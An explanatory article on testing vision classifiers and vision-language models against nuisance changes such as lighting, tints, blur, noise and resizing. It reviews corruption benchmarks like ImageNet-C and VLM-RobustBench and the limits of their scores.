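# Testing the robustness of vision models beyond changes in lighting

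## What a nuisance variable is and how it enters an image

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns an answer about it. An image classifier returns one label from a fixed list, such as "coffee mug". A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a written question and answers in text. Some robots and vehicles run models that turn camera images directly into movements. All of these models are used in conditions that their developers never photographed, and their answers sometimes change when they shouldn't. For example, a classifier might give the same mug a different label after somebody switches on a desk lamp.

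A nuisance variable is a condition that changes the image but not the correct answer to the question asked about it. If the question is "Is this a mug?", the colour of the lamp lighting the scene is a nuisance variable. To test robustness, researchers change nuisance variables and count how many of the model's answers stay correct.

### From the lamp to the prediction

The light falling on a red mug on a desk comes from a source, such as a lamp, that emits some amount of energy at each wavelength. The illuminant is the light falling on a scene, described by its energy at each wavelength. Dimming the lamp changes the total energy, replacing a cool bulb with a warm one changes the balance of wavelengths, and moving the lamp changes where the shadows fall.

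The mug's surface absorbs part of this light and reflects the rest. Red glaze reflects mostly long wavelengths, and glossy glaze adds a small highlight whose position depends on the lamp and the viewer. The camera receives only the combined effect of lamp and glaze. For *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed a robot arm stacking red, green and blue cubes inside a curtained box with eight programmable lamps. A cube could nearly vanish when the light matched its colour. Under red light, a pale desk also reflects red, so a red object loses contrast against the desk.

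Things between the mug and the camera also change the image. A tinted window removes some wavelengths, and steam lowers the contrast. A laptop lid may cover the lower half of the mug. This is called occlusion, which means that something in front of an object hides part of it. The image also depends on the viewpoint. From above, the mug looks like a circle with a stub. From one side, the handle is hidden, and from across the room, the mug is a few dozen pixels wide.

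The lens blurs whatever lies out of focus and darkens the corners of the frame. The sensor collects light for a set exposure time. A short exposure leaves visible noise, and a long one turns bright areas plain white. Two exposures differ slightly even when nobody changes anything. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart, without touching the phone. MobileNetV2, a small classifier, labelled one photograph "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

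A chip or program in the camera, the image signal processor, turns the sensor's output into a picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the usual steps. The processor subtracts the signal that the sensor gives in total darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and reduces noise. It then scales the three colour channels so that neutral surfaces look neutral (white balance), converts the sensor's own colours to a standard set, and squeezes the range of brightness into what a screen can show. *FreqAdapt* (2026) adds the last step, in which the camera rounds each value to 8 bits, or 256 levels, and usually discards some detail to save space, as in a JPEG file.

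Manufacturers choose different settings for these steps. White balance doesn't always cancel the lamp's colour, because manufacturers of commercial cameras often tune it for a pleasing result rather than a neutral one, as *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences* (2025) points out. So the camera itself can give the mug a tint, which is a shift of all or part of the image towards one colour.

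Cidon and colleagues also measured how much the choice of camera mattered. They mounted five phones in front of a screen in a curtained room and photographed the same pictures with each. For 14–17% of the pictures, the classifier was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, so comparing accuracies alone would have missed most of these disagreements. To separate the causes, the team then took raw files from two of the phones. Saving the files in four different formats produced such disagreements on 9.66% of images, and converting them with two different photo programs produced them on 14.11%. The classifier is old, and its exact rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but photographs still pass through the same steps.

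The last stage is easy to forget because it happens after the photograph is finished. Software shrinks the image to the size the model accepts, or cuts it into tiles. Many VLMs pick the layout from the image's dimensions, so one extra row of pixels can change the layout. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a one-pixel difference in height switched a model from four tiles to two and changed its answer from "24" to "1". Across seven models and four sets of questions, one-pixel changes that switched the layout flipped answers between right and wrong more often than one-pixel changes that did not, by 5.59 percentage points on average.

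Resizing can also hide a change. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports on three VLMs that shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels. Blur and noise applied to the full-size image had almost no effect on how often the models' answers followed the image, but the same settings had a clear effect when applied after resizing. A term like "strong blur" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the blur was applied before or after resizing.

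### Shifts, corruptions and invariance

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training images and the images it is given in testing or use. For example, every mug in the training set might be in daylight, while the user's mug sits under an orange lamp. Images of a kind absent, or nearly absent, from the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Whether an image is OOD depends on the training set, so the mug under the lamp is OOD for this model but not for one trained on mugs in similarly lit restaurants. For this reason, when Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) built the ten-category object test in *OOD-CV*, three people went through the training images and removed those that looked too much like the test images.

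The mix of labels can also shift, which is different from a change in a nuisance variable. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of mugs and 60% of bowls. It scores 75% on a shelf with equal numbers of each and 87% on a shelf where nine objects in ten are mugs, although the lamp, camera and model are the same and the classifier is no more robust. A fair test of a nuisance variable keeps the mix of labels fixed, most simply by altering copies of the same photographs.

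A corruption is a computed alteration of a finished image, such as added noise or blur, used as a test. Its severity is the strength of the alteration. In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) multiplied every red, green and blue value in 50,000 photographs by the same factor, at 24 severities, and capped the results at the maximum of 255. ResNet50, a standard classifier, correctly labelled 85.75% of the unaltered images, 79.99% at half brightness and 53.92% at 2.9 times the original brightness. Dividing the last figure by the first gives a robustness score of 0.63.

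A corruption is applied to the finished image, so it skips most of the image-formation chain. For example, doubling the pixel values does not have the same effect as doubling the light from the lamp. A brighter lamp would have given the sensor more light and relatively less noise, and an automatic camera would probably have shortened the exposure.

A model is invariant to a transformation if its output or internal features stay the same when the input is transformed: *f*(*g*·*x*) = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the image, *g* the transformation and *f* the model or some part of it. It is equivariant if the features change in a predictable way: *f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*′·*f*(*x*), where *g*′ is a known operation on the features. Invariance is the special case in which *g*′ leaves the features unchanged. If the mug moves to the right in the image, then in many networks the pattern of features moves right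 with it (equivariance), while the label remains "mug" (invariance).

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a robot controller on this principle in *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*. Its first layer makes eight copies of each camera image at different brightness shifts. If the whole scene gets darker by one of the built-in steps, the copies change places, and a later layer removes the difference by taking the maximum over all eight. This invariance is exact only while no pixel reaches pure black or pure white, where information is lost.

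*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) separates nuisances that have the mathematical structure of a group, which means among other things that every change has an inverse, from those that do not. Brightening can undo darkening, but if a laptop hides half of a mug, nothing done to the image can bring that half back, and a model has to work from what is still visible.

### The question decides what counts as a nuisance

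Which factors in an image are nuisances depends on the task, as *Visual Representations* (2014) notes. Colour, for example, is irrelevant to "is this a mug?" but decisive for "is the traffic light red?". *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance relative to a task *y*, as anything *n* that affects the image *x* but shares no information with *y*. This is written *I*(*y*; *n*) = 0 and means that knowing *n* does not help anyone guess *y*. The paper also proves that, for a discrete set of answers, the image can always be written as a function of the answer and a nuisance, *x* = *f*(*y*, *n*).

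The statistical definition of a nuisance variable is slightly stricter than the everyday one, because it requires that the variable carry no information about the label. If every mug in a photo collection stood under a warm kitchen lamp, and nothing else did, the lamp's colour would not count as a nuisance in that collection, even though it has no bearing on whether an object is a mug. A model trained on those photographs can score well by relying on the lamp's colour, then fail on photographs taken in an office.

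Lighting can also be what a model is asked to identify. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) describes a test in which VLMs answer questions about 458 scenes with cast shadows, including which direction the light comes from. A model whose features were fully invariant to light direction could only guess the answer to that question.

Invariance hurts performance when a later task needs the discarded information. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) measured this effect in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*. They trained a robot model on images with randomly altered colours, including hues from anywhere on the colour circle. On one set of simulated tasks, the model then did as well in greyscale (90.5%) as in colour (89.8%). But when a real arm was told to pick a red or a blue ball of identical shape, it succeeded in only 48.8% of trials under ordinary light, compared with 78.8% for the same model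 trained without the altered images. About nine in ten of the failures came from grasping the wrong colour. When they varied brightness and saturation but not hue, success rose to 95.0%, which points to the hue changes as the cause.

A nuisance variable can affect some tasks more than others. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, unfamiliar weather hurt a classifier most, lowering its accuracy from 85.2% to 69.2%. An unfamiliar background most hurt a model that locates objects, lowering its score from 72.6% to 35.6%. A third task was to estimate an object's orientation in space, a variable that the classifier had to ignore.

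### Lighting is several variables

Lighting on the mug can vary in at least four ways. A change in intensity makes the whole image brighter or darker. A change in colour scales the red, green and blue channels by different amounts. A change in direction moves the shading and the highlight around the mug, and may not change the average brightness. A shadow darkens one region and gives it an edge, which a model may confuse with the edge of an object. A single brightness factor cannot imitate changes in colour, direction or shadow.

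The test by Hu and colleagues, which has "light and shadow" in its title, only multiplies all pixel values by the same number, so it changes only the intensity of the finished image. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) edits the lamps inside a simulated robot scene, varying intensity, direction, colour and shadow. A single variant may change several of these at once, however, so a failure cannot be clearly attributed to one of them. Colour and intensity are also hard to separate with real lamps. In the box that Jin and colleagues built, the white light for the cube-stacking task measured 700 lux, the red 172 and the blue 72. A robot that failed there under blue light might have failed because of the colour or because the light was nearly ten times dimmer than the white.

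Yang and colleagues directly tested whether success on one component carries over to the rest. They placed two ready-made image-brightening networks, RetinexNet and Zero-DCE, in front of an ordinary robot controller. The table gives average success rates in simulation.

| | Uniform darkening | Mixed lighting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 44.3% | 40.9% |
| With RetinexNet | 73.7% | 44.5% |
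| With Zero-DCE | 74.2% | 56.9% |

Each network has an advantage of about 30 points on the darkening test. Under the mixed changes, one keeps roughly half of that advantage and the other almost none, a difference that could not have been predicted from the first column.

The gap is larger between stages of the chain. In the study by Fei and colleagues, a robot model called π0 succeeded in 94.2% of unaltered tasks and 79.6% under changed light, but only 15.8% after the camera moved. For several models that had resisted the lighting changes, the team also replaced the main camera's picture with black, leaving only the view from a camera on the robot's wrist. The models still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks. The team concluded that the wrist camera's close view, which lighting affects less, explained much of their resistance to lighting changes. If so, the result reflects camera placement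 at least as much as how the models handle light.

A benchmark's coverage is the extent to which passing it implies robustness to conditions, or combinations of conditions, that it didn't test. Seven stages with just five settings each would make 78,125 combinations, far more than anyone photographs, so every benchmark samples only a few of them.

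## What the standard corruption benchmarks test

Photographing thousands of objects under new lamps and from new angles is slow and expensive, so many robustness tests apply corruptions to images that already have labels or questions. A test covers only the nuisance variables that its corruptions change.

### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is the template for these tests. It is built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied fifteen corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, which researchers keep out of training. Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. The table sorts the fifteen corruptions by what they imitate.

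| What the corruption imitates | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Light on the scene | brightness, contrast |
| Weather, ice on the lens, a frosted window | fog, snow, frost, glass blur |
| Poor focus or a moving camera | defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur |
| Sensor noise and data errors | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Resizing and saving | pixelation, JPEG compression |
| No single physical cause | elastic distortion, which stretches small regions |

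Of the fifteen corruptions, only brightness and contrast represent changes in lighting. None simulates coloured light, a tinted filter, an obstruction in front of the object or a new viewpoint. Glass blur is close to a tinted filter, but the glass it imitates is colourless. Snow and frost hide some pixels, as an obstruction would, but they fall across the whole frame rather than on a chosen part of the object.

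Hendrycks and Dietterich also made four extra corruptions for researchers to use while developing models: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. They wanted to test how well models work on unfamiliar corruptions, so anyone who fitted a model to the main fifteen would overestimate its robustness. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturation makes colours stronger or weaker. The extra set therefore comes closer to testing occlusion and colour than the main set does, but it doesn't count towards the score.

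The score for one corruption, called the corruption error, compares a model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It is the sum of the model's error rates at the five severities, divided by the sum of AlexNet's:

CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Suppose a classifier mislabels 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the photographs at five increasing levels of fog. If its error rates add up to 2.5 and AlexNet's add up to 4.2, its corruption error for fog is 2.5 / 4.2, or about 60%. Dividing by AlexNet's total adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. For example, fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for all fifteen corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet's mCE is 100%.

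A model can have a low mCE because it is more accurate on every image, clean or corrupted. A second score, the relative corruption error, therefore subtracts each model's error on clean photographs before taking the ratio. If the classifier in the example mislabels 24% of clean photographs and AlexNet mislabels 43.5%, the classifier's relative corruption error is (2.5 − 5 × 0.24) / (4.2 − 5 × 0.435), or about 64%.

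A network can do better than AlexNet on one score and worse on the other. ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9% of clean photographs. Its mCE of 76.7% means that it made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its average relative score of 105.0% means that corruption lowered its accuracy slightly more than it lowered AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks. Some larger networks did better on both scores, such as ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%.

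The mCE gives all fifteen corruptions equal weight, regardless of how often they occur in the world. Seven of them are types of noise or blur, so a classifier can improve its mCE a good deal by handling those better while remaining just as fragile when the light source changes. The result also depends on how much the chosen corruptions overlap. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines two corruptions as overlapping when networks robust to one tend to be robust to the other.

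A companion test, ImageNet-P, includes small movements. It uses sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph gradually slides, tilts, shrinks or changes in some other way, and measures how often a model's answer changes. When only the scale changed, the answer from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, differed between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. The tilt only rotates the flat picture slightly, so it never reveals a side of the object that was hidden in the original photograph.

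### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), released in March 2026, is a much broader test for VLMs. It uses 49 alterations. Of these, 42 are applied at low, medium and high severity, and the other seven, such as flips, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings in total. The team tested eleven open-weight models (models anyone can download) from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The main results are averages over nine of them. The team reported separately on the other two, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

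The questions are multiple choice and come from two existing benchmarks. The 869 questions from MMBench mostly concern what is visible in the image. The 532 from MMMU-Pro resemble professional exam questions and have ten options each. Only the image changes between settings, while the question, options and answer key stay the same.

VLMs can answer some questions without the image, because the wording gives the answer away or because they guess correctly. Saxena and colleagues therefore also tested every model with no image. A model's visual gain is its accuracy with the clean image minus its accuracy with none. This gain averaged 46.7 percentage points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The benchmark's relative corruption error is the accuracy lost when the image is altered, divided by the visual gain. The ImageNet-C score of the same name is calculated differently. At 100%, the model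 is as accurate with no image as with the altered one.

The table shows the average loss on MMBench for some of the settings. The last column divides it by the average visual gain.

| Alteration | Loss (points) | Share of visual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 | 3% |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 7% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 7% |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 15% |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 17% |
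| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 22% |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 22% |
| Strong enlargement | 31 | 66% |

The figure for darkening, which cuts brightness to a tenth, is less certain than the others. The paper gives an average loss of 1.6 points in one place but 4.0 for the Qwen family in another, which is hard to reconcile with its count of changed answers. Both figures are well below the loss from mild glass blur.

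Strong enlargement, which the paper calls upsampling, was the worst setting on MMBench for every model, with losses of 26 to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues attribute these losses to artefacts that appear when software fills in the new pixels. This explanation is incomplete, because enlarging a picture smoothly removes nothing from it, and a person would barely notice the change. The losses may come partly from how each model's software shrinks or tiles a very large image, as in the one-pixel cases that Lin and colleagues described.

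Longer reasoning gave almost no advantage when the model could not read the image. On clean MMMU-Pro images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% and the reasoning version of the same size scored 50.0%. After strong enlargement, they scored about 26% and 27%, respectively.

The relative corruption error becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro, so a loss of 7.4 points gave it an error above 100%. Its average error over all 133 settings was −6.8%, meaning that it was more accurate on average with damaged images. The model probably hardly used the images on those questions, rather than benefiting from the damage, so its answers there are weak evidence about robustness.

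Unlike ImageNet-C, the benchmark contains masks that hide part of the image. The appendix lists the five most harmful alterations for each model at each severity, so it reports results for masks only where they did unusual harm, and the figures are not averages for all nine models. The strong centre mask appears in the MMBench lists of three models and lowered their scores by 5.7 to 9.0 points. A mild grid of masked squares lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.8 points in the five lists where it appears. On MMMU-Pro, the strong grid lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by 7.4 points.

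Hue shift, which rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour circle, appears in none of the lists, so there is an upper limit on how much it lowered scores. On MMBench, a shift of 10 degrees lowered no model's score by more than 2.8 points, but for 90 degrees the upper limit is as high as 12.7 points for some models. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy rose by less than half a point at 10 degrees, probably by chance. A hue shift leaves a white wall white, whereas a red lamp turns it red. None of the benchmark's colour settings scales the red, green and blue channels by different amounts, as a coloured lamp or filter would.

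### When the correct answer changes too

The answer key stays the same under every alteration, even when the alteration changes the correct answer. If a mug stands to the left of a laptop, a horizontal flip puts it on the right, and a model that correctly answers "right" is marked wrong. Flips also mirror written words, and a vertical flip swaps above and below. Colour inversion changes the answers to questions about colour, since a red car turns cyan, and in greyscale such questions may have no answer.

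The horizontal flip lowered the score by 6.9 points, or about 60 of the 869 questions. If about 60 questions concerned left and right or small print, and a model had answered them all correctly before the flip, they could account for the entire loss. The true share is probably smaller, but it can't be calculated from the published totals. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a second answer key for flipped images, or a score restricted to questions whose answers the flip doesn't change. Until then, the results for flips and inversion are weak evidence of fragility. The result for glass blur is stronger evidence, because mild blur doesn't change the colour of the car or which side of the laptop the mug is on.

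The same doubt applies to other alterations. In MMBench, questions about an image's style had the largest average loss across all settings, at 5.3 points. Some of the alterations, such as reducing a photograph to four brightness levels per channel, arguably change its style.

A related problem is that strong corruptions can remove the evidence altogether. For *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 273 questions that come with text, sound and either an image or a video. They corrupted each input at four severities and had annotators reject every altered image or recording that a person could no longer interpret. The annotators kept 95.6% at the lowest severity and 63.9% at the highest, and rejected 83% of the images with the strongest occlusion.

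Such a check makes the remaining losses easier to interpret, but the images that pass it are probably the easier ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.3 points under the strongest occlusion, measured on the minority of images in which a person could still see enough. Kang and colleagues therefore treat that figure as a lower limit on the loss.

### Severity is a poor guide to difficulty

Higher severity doesn't always make an image harder for a model. Saxena and colleagues checked, for every model and corruption, whether the loss grew from low to medium to high severity. The order broke at least once in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro.

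Some of these reversals are certainly due to chance. The count includes reversals caused by a single answer, and four out of five low-severity losses on MMBench were at most one point, or about nine questions. If severity had no effect and the three results were randomly ordered, they would be out of the expected order in five cases out of six. A different sample of questions could also reverse two results half a point apart. The team argues that its fixed random seeds rule out sampling variation, but a seed fixes only the pattern of noise or blur.

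Glass blur is a more convincing case because the reversal is large and recurs across models. For the three InternVL models, the average loss fell from 9.8 points at low severity to 8.3 at medium and 7.1 at high. For the three Qwen models, it fell from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1. The only setting the paper lists for this corruption is the width of a blur. A wider blur may smooth over the jagged edges the glass effect leaves, so an image that looks worse to a person could be easier for the model.

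Overexposure shows a similar pattern in *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether repairing a model's internal features after corruption also improves its answers. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the unmodified model's accuracy rose from 56.8% at the mildest overexposure to 58.6% and then 60.5% at the strongest. The results for blur were closer to what would be expected, with accuracy of 59.3%, 59.8% and 55.3% from mildest to strongest.

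Comparisons between different corruptions are even weaker. Nobody has put "strong darkening" and "mild glass blur" on a common scale, so it isn't contradictory that the mild blur does more harm. Severity labels don't transfer between benchmarks either, since Saxena and colleagues reused corruption types from ImageNet-C but chose their own strengths. A result is much easier to interpret when it is reported with the actual setting, such as "brightness multiplied by 0.1", than with the word "high".

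### What happens to individual answers

Corrupting images makes some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, and the loss of accuracy is the difference between the two. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called Bench-C to track both changes. They began with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and ran three small VLMs on them under 19 corruptions at five severities. They kept 849 questions, favouring those on which the small models' answers varied most across severities and those that differed most from questions already chosen.

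This selection makes differences between models easier to see, because questions that every model answers correctly under every corruption can't distinguish between them. It also makes Bench-C overstate how often corruption changes an answer in ordinary use, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge. The corruptions are blur, noise, weather, digital artefacts and changes in light and tone, so Bench-C has much the same gaps as ImageNet-C.

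Across 13 VLMs, corruption turned 12.0% of all answers from correct to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to correct. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, although almost 17% of answers changed between correct and wrong. As severity increased, more answers changed in both directions. Sui and colleagues interpret the increase in wrong-to-correct changes as instability rather than genuine correction. This is plausible, because a model that changes a wrong answer will sometimes choose the right one by chance.

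An answer can also stay correct while the model's support for it weakens. The team measured this from the probabilities each model assigned to the options. If a model gives the correct option 90% on the clean image and 55% on a blurred one, accuracy doesn't change, but the gap between its confidence in the correct answer and full confidence grows from 0.10 to 0.45. The team's robustness alignment score (RAS) records this as −0.35. It also subtracts a penalty when a model becomes more certain while its confidence becomes less accurate. The average RAS was −0.019 among answers that stayed correct, so most of them lost little support, and −0.709 among answers that changed from correct to wrong.

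The ranking of models depends on which score is used. Of the thirteen models, Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on both clean images (66.7%) and corrupted ones (55.2%), but the lowest robustness score, 0.83. Falcon2 had the highest robustness score, 0.91, but answered only 40.0% of the questions about corrupted images correctly. A model that is often wrong on clean images has less accuracy to lose. Someone choosing a model for a foggy harbour would usually want Qwen2.5-VL.

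### Results on newer models

The models in VLM-RobustBench have at most 30 billion parameters, and those in Bench-C are older. On a sample of 100 questions, Sui and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost 7.6 points and Qwen3-VL-Plus lost 8.4, close to the average for their main group. Several later studies test stronger models but use fewer corruptions.

Noise has lowered some models' accuracy only slightly. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercially hosted models on geometry and physics using computer-drawn scenes, first clean and then with grain added at three strengths. With the strongest grain, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.1 points lower than on clean images, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.1 points lower and Claude Opus 5 6.1 points lower. Claude Opus 5 had the second-highest accuracy on clean images but the largest loss, so a good clean score did not guarantee resistance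 to noise.

In Kang and colleagues' test, noise did more harm than any other visual corruption. At the highest severity, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10.6 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash 15.6, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost 3.3. The six proprietary models lost 11.6 points on average and the eight open ones 11.3, so the stronger models were no more resistant. The two studies used different images and noise settings, and either could explain their different results.

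The effect of blur depends heavily on the task. Strong defocus blur lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by less than half a point in the test by Kang and colleagues, where text and sound could make up for a poor picture. In *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), models had to operate appliances by finding small buttons, icons and labels. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 55.0% of tasks with clear images. Its success rate fell to 51.9%, 40.9% and 38.5% as Gaussian blur increased.

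Rotation lowered scores the most among the simple image changes in a test on scientific charts. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) had eight models describe charts and scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 on the original charts, 91.3 with noise, 87.0 with low contrast and 70.2 after rotation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.2, 90.2, 85.1 and 72.0 on the same versions. The models left things out, attached labels to the wrong elements and misdescribed the structure of the chart. Some of the structural errors may not be real failures, as leaving out a legend is, because turning a chart changes which way its bars run but doesn't remove its legend.

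## Coloured light, filters and tints

A red lamp and blue-tinted sunglasses both change the colours that reach a camera. No corruption in ImageNet-C or VLM-RobustBench imitates either effect. Both effects follow from how a camera turns light into three numbers per pixel.

### From wavelengths to three numbers

A colour camera measures light in three channels, each sensitive to a different band of wavelengths. For a matte surface behind a filter, the value *p* in one channel is a sum over all visible wavelengths λ:

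*p* = Σ *I*(λ) × *S*(λ) × *F*(λ) × *ρ*(λ)

Here *I* is the energy of the illuminant at each wavelength, *S* is the fraction the surface reflects, *F* is the fraction the filter lets through (its transmittance), and *ρ* is the sensitivity of the channel. The red, green and blue values of a pixel differ only because *ρ* differs.

*Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives the equation without a filter and includes a second term for glossy surfaces. That term omits *S* because a highlight reflects the lamp's light without taking on the colour of the surface. The white spot on a glossy red mug is therefore a clue to the colour of the lamp.

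A finished photograph no longer contains the full spectra, so software usually approximates a filter by three constants, one for each channel. The approximation is exact if the filter transmits the same fraction of every wavelength to which a channel responds. Suppose a red mug has the values (0.60, 0.20, 0.15) in white light, in linear RGB, where each number is proportional to an amount of light. A bluish filter transmits 0.3 of the red, 0.6 of the green and 0.9 of the blue:

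(0.60 × 0.3, 0.20 × 0.6, 0.15 × 0.9) = (0.18, 0.12, 0.135)

The mug now looks a dull greyish pink. Its red value has dropped from three times its green value to one and a half times. Dividing by the filter's constants restores the original values of (0.60, 0.20, 0.15), but dividing by 0.3 also makes any noise in the red channel more than three times stronger.

A filter that passes no red at all turns the mug into (0, 0.12, 0.135). Through the same filter, a dark green mug with the values (0.10, 0.20, 0.15) gives the same pixel, so no later processing of that pixel can tell the two mugs apart. The milder filter also leaves a problem, because a model isn't given the filter's constants. A greyish pink mug in white light could produce (0.18, 0.12, 0.135) without any filter, and the two mugs can be distinguished only by using the rest of the image.

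The three constants can also fail even when the filter is known. For example, a red channel might respond equally to light at 600 and 650 nanometres. One surface reflects 60% at both wavelengths, and another reflects 90% at the first and 30% at the second. In white light, both have a red value of 0.60. A filter that passes all the light at 600 nanometres and a fifth of it at 650 lowers the two values to 0.36 and 0.48, so no single constant is right for both surfaces. Such errors are largest when a filter's transmission or a lamp's output changes sharply with wavelength, as the output of coloured LEDs does.

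Another complication is that ordinary image files don't store linear values. A simple power curve would do little harm, because multiplying a linear value *p* by *k* would still multiply the stored value by a constant: (*k* × *p*)^γ = *k*^γ × *p*^γ. But cameras also mix the channels when they convert to standard colours, adjust saturation, and treat shadows and highlights differently. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, found that scaling the channels of finished images corrected tints poorly for this reason. A test that multiplies the channels of a JPEG file therefore only roughly imitates coloured light.

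### When a coloured lamp is the same as a lens filter

The equation multiplies the illuminant by the filter, so in a room with one lamp, a mug's pixel values are the same whether the filter is over the lamp or the lens. In a scene this simple, a tester can use whichever placement is easier. The table shows where the two placements give different results.

| Scene | Filter over the lamp | Filter over the lens |
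|---|---|---|
| Objects that only reflect the lamp's light | Tinted | Tinted in the same way |
| Traffic light or phone screen | Its own light stays the same | Tinted like everything else |
| Lamp and daylight together | Tint strongest where the lamp dominates | Same tint everywhere |
| Filter covering half of the lamp or lens view | Patch of coloured light on the objects | Tinted region that stays fixed in the frame |

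Traffic lights matter most in practice. An orange street lamp tints the cars at a junction but leaves the red signal red. A lens filter that blocks red makes the signal nearly black, so it looks switched off. A wrong answer to "Is the traffic light red?" is then no sign of poor robustness, because the filter has removed the information needed to answer.

No single set of three constants can undo the tint from two light sources. If a yellow lamp stands on a desk beside a window, the shadows it casts receive mostly daylight and look blue next to the rest of the desk. Xie and colleagues note that methods for estimating the colour of the light typically assume a single illuminant. That assumption is false in most furnished rooms.

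If a lamp and an object are both behind a tinted window, the light crosses the glass once on its way to the camera. If the lamp is instead on the camera's side, the light crosses the glass twice, and the constants (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) become (0.09, 0.36, 0.81). The glass also reflects whatever is in front of it. A uniform tint applied to a finished image reproduces neither the second crossing nor the reflections.

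The camera's automatic white balance removes part of the tint. How much it removes depends on what else is in the frame, so the same pair of sunglasses over the lens can give different tints in two photographs taken a moment apart.

### Why hue rotation and colour jitter are different

Most computed colour tests and training methods change colours in ways that no ordinary filter could. A hue rotation, for example, turns every RGB colour around the line of greys from black to white. A rotation of 120 degrees moves each value one channel along, so the red mug at (0.60, 0.20, 0.15) becomes green at (0.15, 0.60, 0.20).

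To turn the mug green as hue rotation does, a filter would have to triple the green light, but filters can only remove light. Combining a filter with a higher camera exposure could turn the mug green, but it would also turn a white wall green, which hue rotation doesn't do.

Colour jitter randomly changes the colours of training images. One common version adds a random amount to each channel, which gives black pixels a colour, whereas black stays black behind any filter. Another version shifts the hue and scales the saturation and brightness. Afifi and Brown point out that such methods often produce colours that are rare in reality, such as green skin and purple grass. Multiplying each channel by its own random factor is closer to the effect of a real filter, especially on linear values.

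A good score on hue-rotated images is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle tinted glass. A bad score is also hard to interpret, because the correct label may depend partly on hue, as it does for some flowers.

### White-balance errors

Cameras tint images when they estimate the colour of the light incorrectly. Afifi and Brown suspected that classifiers would handle such images badly, because people tend to discard strongly tinted photographs, so collections from the web contain few of them.

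Labelling a new set of tinted photographs would have been a huge task, so they simulated the errors on photographs that already had labels. They started with 1,797 other photographs that had raw sensor data. Software had developed each one correctly and in ten other versions, which combined five white-balance settings with two styles of colour processing. For each version, they fitted a formula that turned the correct colours into the altered ones. The formula used the red, green and blue values, their squares and the product of each pair, so it could reproduce some of the processing that simple scaling cannot.

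To tint a new photograph, the program looked up the 25 reference photographs with the most similar mix of colours. It then blended their formulas, giving the closest matches the most weight. Afifi and Brown applied this to ImageNet's validation photographs, leaving out 899 that were already grey, and obtained 491,010 test images.

Tinting the images lowered the accuracy of six classifiers, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, by between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points. Two networks that label every pixel of a scene were scored by how far the predicted and true regions overlap, and their scores fell by 2.3 and 3.1 points. These losses are more serious than they look because overlap scores on this dataset are low even without tinting. A third network, SegNet, scored only 20.8% on unaltered images and 18.0% on tinted ones.

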